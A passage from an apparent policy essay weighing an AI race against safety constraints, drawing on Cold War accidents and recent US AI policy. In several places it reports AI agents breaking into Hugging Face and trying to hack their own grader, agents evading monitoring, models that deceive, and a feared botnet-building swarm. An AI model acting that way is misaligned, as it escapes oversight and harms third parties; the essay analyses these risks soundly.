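The investigating commission blamed a flaw in the control system and the managers' overconfidence, but the deadline explains why people were repairing a fuelled missile at all. The repair saved no time. A second R-16 arrived at the range on 1 January 1961, according to RussianSpaceWeb, and the first flight took place on 2 February. If Nedelin had scrapped the first missile, he would probably have flown the second by about then. Success in October would have brought the first flight forward by only about three months, in time for the anniversary.

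### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked out where 66 of the victims had been in the first week of April. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, which ran from a military biological laboratory in the direction the wind had blown on 2 April. Livestock died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

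The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used interviews, autopsy notes and gravestones to count 66 deaths. A government list drawn up to compensate the families has 68 names, and the earlier Soviet account gave 64.

The cause was apparently a missing exhaust filter. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace it. He also said that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown the other way. That estimate seems too high. At a ceramics factory downwind, between 1% and 2% of the workers fell ill. The same rate across the whole city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases.

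Forgetting the filter was negligent, and there is little sign that anybody was in a hurry. Secrecy then made the accident worse, because the army did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. About 20 of the victims had died by the time doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April.

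The Soviet Union would have lost nothing important by running a slower programme. It already had thousands of nuclear weapons, it had signed a treaty banning biological ones, and the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The leak also helped worsen relations with Washington, according to the National Security Archive.

### The missile gap

American politicians of Nedelin's time thought their own country was the one falling behind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, far more than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this idea by boasting about his factories. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. The missile that was supposed to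 give the Soviet Union a practical long-range force blew up on its launch pad two weeks before he won the election.

In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 missile launchers. The missile gap favoured the United States, which still went on to deploy 1,000 missiles of a single type, the Minuteman. The Soviet Union had about 200 R-16s in service by 1965.

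The early estimates were understandable, because Soviet secrecy hid the truth and a careful official in 1958 could have feared the worst on the available evidence. But each side's fear gave the other a reason to build more weapons. President Eisenhower had seen spy-plane photographs and doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not publish them without revealing how he had got them, so the public debate went on without the best evidence.

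A mistake of this kind can reverse the result of the break-even rule. Suppose a government thinks the chance of rival domination is 40% if it develops carefully and 5% if it races. It will accept a large increase in accident risk in order to race. If the chance with careful development is really 10%, racing lowers the chance of domination by 5 points instead of 35, and the same increase in accident risk may no longer be justified.

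### Harmful or self-defeating?

A defender of these programmes can admit the accidents and still argue that the harm was bearable. Both superpowers obtained a nuclear deterrent, and neither attacked the other. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War. If its bomb lowered the chance of another such war by only one percentage point, it saved 270,000 lives in expectation. That is far more than the number who died on Nedelin's launch pad and at Sverdlovsk, and probably more than Mayak killed. On this view the programmes harmed their own side but were not self-defeating, because they left it safer overall.

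The defence works much better for the programmes than for the shortcuts. A shortcut should be judged by comparing the programme with and without it. If the Soviet Union had repaired the cooler, cleared the launch pad and replaced the filter, it would have had the same deterrent and fewer of its citizens would have died. Only the wartime rush at Hanford and the early dumping at Mayak clearly saved time that might have mattered. The emergency argument for an AI race has to pass this narrower test, because it is an argument for dropping safety constraints and not merely for building AI.

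An accident could have made one of the programmes self-defeating by delaying it long enough to give the rival a lasting advantage. The Nedelin disaster killed several senior engineers, but the Soviet Union launched another intercontinental missile from the same range 12 weeks later.

The arms race as a whole would have been self-defeating if the weapons had started the war they were meant to prevent, perhaps through a false alarm. Nobody knows how likely that was. If the race added 5 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war and removed only 2 points from the chance of conquest, it made both countries less safe, unless conquest would have been more than two and a half times as bad as the war. The peaceful end of the Cold War doesn't rule this out, since both countries might have been lucky.

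### Accidents without an upper limit

Most of these accidents had natural limits. Iodine-131 decays within months. Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of about 2.7, but the bomb could not release more energy than its fuel contained. The physicists who had ruled out igniting the atmosphere were also right. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. If the laboratory at Sverdlovsk had leaked a contagious disease instead, people on every continent might have died because of a missing filter.

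A gamble is much easier to justify when the harm it can do is limited. Suppose a shortcut is certain to kill 10,000 people in a country of 200 million. That is 0.005% of the population, so the shortcut saves more lives than it takes, on average, if it lowers the chance of the country's destruction by more than 0.005 percentage points. It might still be wrong to sacrifice the 10,000. Suppose instead that the shortcut will probably hurt nobody but has a 1% chance of destroying the whole country. It then has to lower the chance of destruction from other causes by more than one percentage point, 200 times as much. If the accident would also kill everyone abroad, even that reduction would not make the world as a whole safer.

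Loss of control of a superintelligence could be an accident of this second kind, and its victims could include everyone. It would also leave no chance to learn from the mistake. The Hanford and R-16 programmes could improve because they survived their mistakes. Hanford lengthened its cooling times, and after Nedelin's death his successor on the R-16 commission imposed strict personal responsibility on the staff.

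The Cold War is a poor guide to how often such gambles succeed, because if an arms race had accidentally killed everyone, nobody would be left to record the failure.

Defenders of an AI race believe that AI would let China overpower the United States, so they can't easily reply that AI accidents will have limits too. They could point out that people were able to repair the damage done by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If every later accident is like that, a race could do harm and still leave the nation safer, as the Soviet bomb perhaps did.

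## Telling red tape from safety-critical constraints

A supporter of acceleration can accept the whole case against an all-out race and still want to cut red tape. If she would keep any rule that prevents a catastrophe, the case does not count against her position, because it concerns only constraints whose removal adds danger. But almost everyone who wants to abolish a rule calls it red tape, so she needs a way to tell which rules really are.

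### A test for any rule

Most rules can be classified by their effects on risk and delay. A rule is safety-critical if removing it would raise the probability of catastrophe, and red tape if it causes delay and removing it would not raise that probability. A government faces a hard choice only when a safety-critical rule also causes a delay that matters. It then has to weigh the danger the rule prevents against the danger of the delay.

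A delay matters only if it holds up the whole project. Suppose a company needs six months to get a building permit and 12 months to build a data centre, while the electricity company needs 30 months to connect the site to the grid. If officials granted the permit in a day, the finished building would wait 18 months for power instead of 12, and nobody would train a model any sooner. Cutting the connection time to 20 months would save 10 months.

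The test is deliberately narrow. A law against discrimination by hiring software does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so it would count as red tape if it slowed AI development, even though it might be an excellent law. A government that wanted to suspend it in an emergency would still have to show that doing so would save time that mattered.

### Eight constraints

The table applies the test to typical versions of eight constraints. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

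| Constraint | Would removing it raise the risk of catastrophe? | Does it cost time that matters? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre permits | Not directly, though computing power may arrive sooner | Yes, if construction has to wait | Mostly red tape |
| Grid connection | No, though careless connections can cause blackouts | Often, since a data centre needs power | Shorten the queue, keep the engineering checks |
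| Procurement rules | Rarely, except for rules on what the armed forces may rely on | Little, because they govern buying and not research | Mostly red tape |
| Overlapping state reporting duties | Not if one full report still reaches someone who can act | A little, mainly lawyers' time | Merge them |
| Pre-release testing | Yes | Often weeks, though research can continue | Safety-critical |
| Protection of model weights | Yes, since a thief can strip out the safeguards | Some, but theft could cost the whole lead | Safety-critical |
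| Containment of agents in training | Yes | Yes, because it slows experiments | Safety-critical |
| Independent audits | Yes, if auditors see enough to find faults | Some, unless they work alongside developers | Safety-critical if thorough |

The supporter is largely right about the first four rows, and a country could gain a lot of time there without endangering anyone. Containment is the row most likely to test her sincerity. An experiment might take one day if agents can download any software from the internet, but three if somebody has to approve each download. A researcher in a hurry will feel that delay every day and see it as red tape.

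### Dull reports and slow permits

Some rules look useless most of the time. Suppose a company files 50 incident reports a year and 49 of them describe trivial faults. The other report might be the only sign, outside the company, that its agents had started to evade monitoring, but an official who read a sample might reasonably conclude that the reports were a waste of effort. Abolishing them would make people less likely to notice the danger in time, although it would not itself cause an accident. It would also remove evidence that officials need to judge other rules by the same test.

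When rules overlap, officials have to apply the test to the whole set as well as to each rule separately. If three states require the same report, each state's requirement is redundant because the other two exist, but an official who abolished all three on that ground would be left with no report.

Slow permits may prevent an AI catastrophe by accident, even though planning offices don't set out to do so. Suppose developers must wait 36 months for the computing power to build a certain kind of system because permits are slow, and researchers need 33 months to find a reliable way to control it. If faster permits let developers build the system in 30 months, it will arrive three months before researchers know how to control it. If researchers needed only 24 months, faster permits would do no harm.

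Nobody knows these dates, so a supporter of faster permits can't be sure faster permits are harmless. Still, slow permits are a poor safety measure. They delay computing power for safety research and hospitals as well as for dangerous systems, they have no effect on existing data centres, and they may send construction abroad. A government could instead offer faster permits to companies that accept outside testing of whatever they train at the new site.

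### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, is probably the best precedent for cutting delays while keeping safeguards. Vaccines normally take years to develop, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than seven months after the government announced the programme in May.

Much of the saving came from doing things at the same time. A company usually waits for the results of one stage before paying for the next, because most vaccine candidates fail. The government instead paid for factories and ordered hundreds of millions of doses while the trials were still going on. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost money and thrown the doses away. Companies also overlapped phases of their trials, and the FDA examined data as they came in. (Pfizer, which made the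 first vaccine to win authorisation, paid for its own development but had a large advance order.)

The programme kept the large placebo-controlled trials. In October 2020 the FDA told companies it wanted at least half the volunteers in such a trial followed for two months after their last dose. AstraZeneca's American trial paused for about six weeks after a volunteer fell ill, and Johnson & Johnson's paused for 11 days. By late November more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19, so the emergency was far more certain than the one in the argument for an AI race, and the harm from each week of waiting was known. Some people still thought the FDA was too cautious and wanted to infect volunteers deliberately to get results sooner.

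The comparison is imperfect because an unproven vaccine can sit harmlessly in a warehouse until the trial ends, while an AI system can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Building data centres, hiring evaluators and preparing tests before a model is ready would be closer to making vaccine doses early than training a more powerful model while the safety tests on the last one are unfinished. Vaccine researchers could also compare illness in two groups of people, and nobody has an equally clear trial for whether a superintelligence is safe.

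### What federal policy has cut

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His White House called the order's requirements "onerous", as the law professor Gilad Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Parts of the order had little to do with catastrophe, but by the test, the reporting duty was not red tape, because reporting the results of tests a company has already run takes very little time, and it gave the government evidence it could not easily get elsewhere.

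Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later, directed officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and undo whatever conflicted with the aim of enhancing America's "global AI dominance". That aim included national security, so an official could have cited national security to defend a safeguard, but the order did not require officials to consider whether removing a safeguard would increase danger.

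The July 2025 AI Action Plan does better. It recommends faster permits and a bigger electricity grid, but also research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government evaluation of the most advanced models for national security risks. Its recommendations are close to what the moderate supporter wants, but they encourage safety work without requiring developers to do any.

The government came closer to a rule on pre-release testing in 2026. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Later that month, Trump was about to sign an order on such testing but cancelled the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others had lobbied against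 the order overnight, and that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

He signed a similar order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The extra 60 days were red tape if evaluators would have found nothing important in them, but there is no public evidence either way. The order also rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence and gives the government no power to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

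The 30 days are a maximum, and a developer can keep doing research in the meantime, so it would fall only slightly behind in a race. The protection is also limited, because the White House order covers models with advanced hacking abilities and concerns what happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late.

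### The effort against state laws

Congress has repeatedly considered stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

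The industry's complaint about duplication is reasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is little evidence of whether state laws slow the work of building more powerful systems.

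State laws fare very differently under the test. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The leading companies were already publishing such frameworks, so the law can hardly slow them much, and its incident reports may give outsiders early warning. An Illinois law that took effect the same month forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers. It protects people from a real wrong but has no bearing on loss of control. An order against "onerous" laws doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of law.

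A ban on state laws with no federal replacement would eliminate reporting requirements entirely, not just the duplicates. Later bills in Congress have offered a replacement. A draft House bill in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years while requiring twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Such duties are among the state rules most likely to reveal a catastrophic danger.

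In November one of the bill's two sponsors proposed changing this to a floor, so that states could keep rules stricter than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A floor would keep the stronger safeguards, but companies might still have to follow several states' rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as deepfakes and fraud to the states. The National Governors Association recommended a similar division in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National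 AI Framework*. That would remove most of the duplication in safety rules, but only if Congress passed federal ones. Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The administration's legal case includes a version of the emergency argument. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, written before Trump signed the December order, finds Trump's claim somewhat weaker than Truman's, because winning a technological race is less directly vital to security than fighting a war. The Senate had also rejected a similar policy.

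### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It fits on one page. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
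- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

Two of the table's safety-critical constraints, containment and independent audits, are on this list. According to Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories call the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". A company that signed the accord can't easily dismiss them as red tape later, and neither can the president, despite his remarks about a hoax.

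The promises are hard to check, though. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so one company could hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one. It also doesn't address protecting model weights from theft. The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day. Until then, a company under pressure can stop taking them at any time, and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause shows how that can happen. The stated purpose of the Super Intelligence Force, a new interagency body, is to keep America in the lead. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

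### Do the rules cost much time?

Abiri doubts that dropping safety rules would gain a nation much at all. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. It depends on three premises:

1. **Durable lead:** a burst of speed without regulation can produce a long-lasting advantage.
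2. **Regulatory drag:** safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race.
3. **Net security gain:** being first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

All three have to be true, so a critic needs to defeat only one.

Abiri disputes that the American lead is durable, citing Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell there from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, although the United States had roughly 10 times as much computing capacity for AI. These figures are old, and exam gaps tend to shrink as both sides approach full marks, even if one model remains much better at harder work. In 2026, Dario Amodei still estimated that Chinese developers were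 at least six months behind. Abiri also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, and people who expect an intelligence explosion believe it would.

His best evidence on drag comes from medicine. In 1992 Congress began reforming drug approval, partly by charging drug companies fees to pay for reviews, and the FDA's median review time then fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. A well-funded regulator with deadlines can evidently work much faster without giving up its tests. But a 9.9-month review would still use up all of a six-month lead.

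Some of Abiri's other evidence is much weaker. He presents as early data about AI a survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted clear regulation, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. He also cites IBM's report that new standards cut the time for clearing outside data by 58%, but IBM was reporting on its own record-keeping, which has little to do with testing a dangerous model. He says that a Chinese safety review held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, and a few pages later he says that most leading Chinese models passed in weeks. Both could be true if the first applicants waited longest, but he cites the delay as evidence that China regulates strictly, then cites the quick approvals as evidence that strict regulation is painless.

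He also admits that bad rules exist. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do. This leaves him closer to the moderate supporter of acceleration than his title suggests, and both have to examine the rules one at a time.

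On the third premise, Abiri argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the means of making biological weapons after that, and eventually produce AGI that nobody can control. He adds that rivals would soon get the same dangerous capabilities, often by copying them. As one example, he wrongly says that the weights of Meta's Llama-3 leaked, citing a 2023 article about an earlier model. That earlier model did leak, so his general point still holds.

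He considers the reply that safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems, so slowing development would slow safety research too. He answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, but lack the understanding to fix them. He adds that regulation need not stop research, and gives the example of the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. They had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, and they agreed to continue under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Such rules do well under the test because they mainly burden the dangerous experiments.

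The weakest part of Abiri's case is his claim that precaution has few downsides if AGI never arrives and many benefits if it does. This leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives first in a rival country because safety rules slowed development at home. That possibility hardly matters when a rule requires a duplicate report, but it is the supporter's whole case when a rule requires containment that triples the length of an experiment. Abiri does not estimate how much delay such a containment rule would cause or how much danger it would prevent.

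## Whether safety and speed can be combined

Many people who want their country to move fast on AI say it can do so without becoming less safe. If they are right, a country can compete with China and keep every rule that prevents a catastrophe. They argue that a country can spend part of its lead on safety, that safety researchers need advanced systems, that customers and armies will choose reliable products, and that the leading developers can slow down together without falling behind.

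### Spending a lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get well ahead and then use part of its lead for safety work. A developer with a long lead can stop to investigate a worrying test result more easily than one with a rival just behind it. On this view, slowing down too early wastes months that would be more useful later, when the systems are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from them.

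Whether a lead is long enough depends on a subtraction:

months to spare = lead − safety cost

A developer with a six-month lead can do four months of safety work and still be two months ahead. With a three-month lead, it has to either stop the work a month early or finish it and come second.

This assumes that the rival does no safety work. If the rival also spends two months on safety, the developer with a three-month lead can do its four months of safety work and still finish a month ahead. Persuading a rival to take two months of precautions therefore helps the developer as much as extending its lead by two months.

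A developer can spend each month of its lead on safety only once. If every new generation of AI needs four months of safety work and the rival does none, a six-month lead covers the first generation, but the developer is two months behind by the end of the second. Using a lead this way works best if the developer can spend all of it at a single critical stage. People who expect an intelligence explosion often think there will be such a stage, but the leader would have to recognise it in time.

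### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A four-month delay for safety work would have left American models three months ahead at the average gap and erased their lead at the narrowest.

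Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer still. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models. This gap is relevant to the race because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their leading models, although it isn't a comparison between countries.

The estimated length of a gap depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI also gives the open-weight gap as 8 points on its index, and it finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Both figures could be right if progress was unusually fast in 2026. Measurement is also difficult because companies release models at intervals and the scores rarely match exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that comparing a lagging model with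 the next one above or below it will make the gap too long or too short, and recommends fitting smooth curves instead. A nation could complete six months of safety work without losing its lead if the open-weight gap is almost seven months, but not if it is four.

Other measures disagree even more. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described it as largely closed, according to Caixin Global (2026). Astral Codex Ten estimates that America has 10 times as much computing power as China, and that this is worth a lead of one to two years. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that, of three critical resources (computing power, energy and talent), China meaningfully lagged only in computing power.

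A government that believed the 2.7% figure might conclude that it had no time for safety work, even if it was a year ahead. American politicians made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. A government could also overestimate its lead, because having more advanced chips doesn't help a country that can't use them to build better models.

The time needed for safety work is harder to estimate than the length of the lead. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Without a plan, nobody can say whether the work will take four months or 10 years, so nobody can say whether a two-year lead would be long enough.

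### Theft and the unwillingness to stop

Theft can put the leading developer behind its rival. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead finishes a model and begins four months of safety work, and a rival steals the weights a month later. The rival can use the model immediately, three months before the developer that built it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage from AI short-lived. A leader that plans to pause therefore needs excellent security first.

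Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, is a slower way to copy a model than stealing it. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies used the technique. A rival needs access to a model's outputs to distil it, so a developer that keeps a new model in-house during testing is at less risk from distillation than from theft.

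A more basic problem is that the leader may never use its lead to slow down. The reasons for racing will seem strongest when it is time to stop. The new system will be more valuable than any before it, and officials who have said for years that second place means subjugation will have to recommend waiting. They could always argue that another month's lead would make it safer to stop later. Anthropic's current policy, for example, commits the company to certain delays only when it has a significant lead, so a delay can depend on somebody's judgment that the lead is big enough.

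A government could reduce the temptation by committing in advance to a rule, such as forbidding anyone to train a system above a certain level until independent evaluators had approved the previous one. But that rule would be a safety constraint, so a government that meant to keep it would not be running an all-out race.

The lead might also run out before the work is finished. The government would then have to let its rival overtake it or go ahead with a system it couldn't control. If it would always go ahead, it is willing to be safe only while it can do so without losing the lead.

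### Research on advanced systems, and by them

Slowing AI development might also slow the research that would make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they give two reasons this could happen. The first is that researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. The second is that powerful systems could do some of the safety research themselves.

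The first reason has considerable merit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

He draws the opposite conclusion about 2026. In his view, current models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and researchers need time to study them. If he is right, the argument supported speed until recently and now supports slowing down. Even today's models may be too weak to teach us much about superintelligence, but that would be a reason to stop and study each new level of capability before building the next.

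The second reason has influenced companies' plans. OpenAI once intended to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems. Google DeepMind similarly hopes to use AI to improve human oversight, or even make it unnecessary. If thousands of automated researchers could do four months of safety work in a week, a very short lead would be enough.

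However, the same systems would also speed up work on capability. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to build and four months to make safe, and one of those four months is spent on judgments that people have to make themselves. If AI then does everything else 10 times as fast, the next generation takes 1.2 months to build and 1.3 months to make safe. Safety work used to take a third as long as building and now takes slightly longer than building. Building would probably have bottlenecks too, such as chip shortages, so the real comparison could be better or worse. Automation helps only if it speeds up safety work at least as much as capability work.

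Developers could improve the balance between safety and speed by giving safety more of their computing power, but a company in a race has a strong reason to use that power for other work. OpenAI promised its alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

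People also might not be able to trust the results. An automated researcher is most useful for problems that people can't solve, but the answers to those problems are often hard to check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to break into the program that graded them. If a system like that did alignment research, it might learn to produce work that its reviewers liked, whether or not the work was right. People could still use it for tasks with clear answers, such as searching code for known faults. But they would have to solve part of the alignment problem before they could rely on it for the rest.

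The argument shows that safety researchers need access to advanced systems, but it doesn't support dropping safety constraints. Developers can give researchers that access while keeping the systems contained and testing them thoroughly. Racing would bring the systems sooner but leave less time to study each one before the next arrived.

### Reliability as an advantage

An uncontrollable AI system is a poor product and an even worse weapon. A bank won't let an AI agent move money if the agent sometimes sends it to the wrong place, and an army won't want drones that attack its own side. A developer that neglected safety might therefore lose the race. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) makes a similar point with the line "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapted from an old military saying.

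Amodei has long argued that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he explains that this means setting an example that competitors find it in their interest to copy, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When new employees join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

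This is one executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible. It may even work for dangers that customers can't see, because AI researchers know more about a developer's faults than its customers do. Researchers can also leave because of what they know. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence.

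The usual commercial argument is weaker for rare failures. Suppose an AI system has a fault that causes a catastrophe once in every 10 billion tasks, and each customer gives it a million tasks a year. Each customer then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off a catastrophe in a given year, and will probably never encounter the fault. But a developer with 10,000 such customers should expect about one catastrophe a year. No customer has much reason to pay for a fix, especially since most of the harm would fall on other people.

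Some failures might not appear in the record. A system that behaved well only because it was too weak to get away with misbehaving would look reliable until it became strong enough. Customers may also reward qualities that make a system dangerous. People will pay for an agent that doesn't give up on a hard task, but in July 2026 the remarkable persistence of OpenAI's agents helped turn a failed test into an attack on another company.

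Armies are more used to planning for rare disasters than most buyers are, and nuclear forces spend heavily to prevent accidental launches. But a military buyer can want a reliable weapon and still be reckless in getting it. The Soviet Union had strong reasons to want an R-16 that worked, yet Nedelin had people repairing a fuelled one on the launch pad.

Competition may produce plenty of the reliability that buyers can observe. But the safety constraints most at risk in a race, such as containment during training, guard against failures nobody has seen yet, and buyers do little to reward those constraints.

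### Slowing down together

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is the most developed attempt to get more time for safety without losing a lead. It responds to two things. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei fears that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He calls his answer "pacing the frontier", by which he means slowing the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. It has three steps:

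1. **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts work inside each company with much the same access as employees, and check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, partly because some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

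The second step could give companies much more time for safety work. Suppose that two American companies are a month apart and both are at least seven months ahead of the nearest Chinese developer. If the leader slows down alone, it can do only a month of extra safety work before its American competitor passes it, but if both slow down together, each can do seven months.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit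 to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Yet he hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels. If the lead is about seven months, as Epoch AI's average suggests, democracies can't gain that much time unless China also slows down or the lead grows.

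Amodei wants to lengthen the lead that the United States and its allies have in AI. He supports export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. The blog gu-log (2026) reports the company's view that if the United States and its allies quickly take such measures, they could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be long enough for an extra year or two. But Amodei expects the botnet danger by September 2027 at the latest, so the longer lead might come too late.

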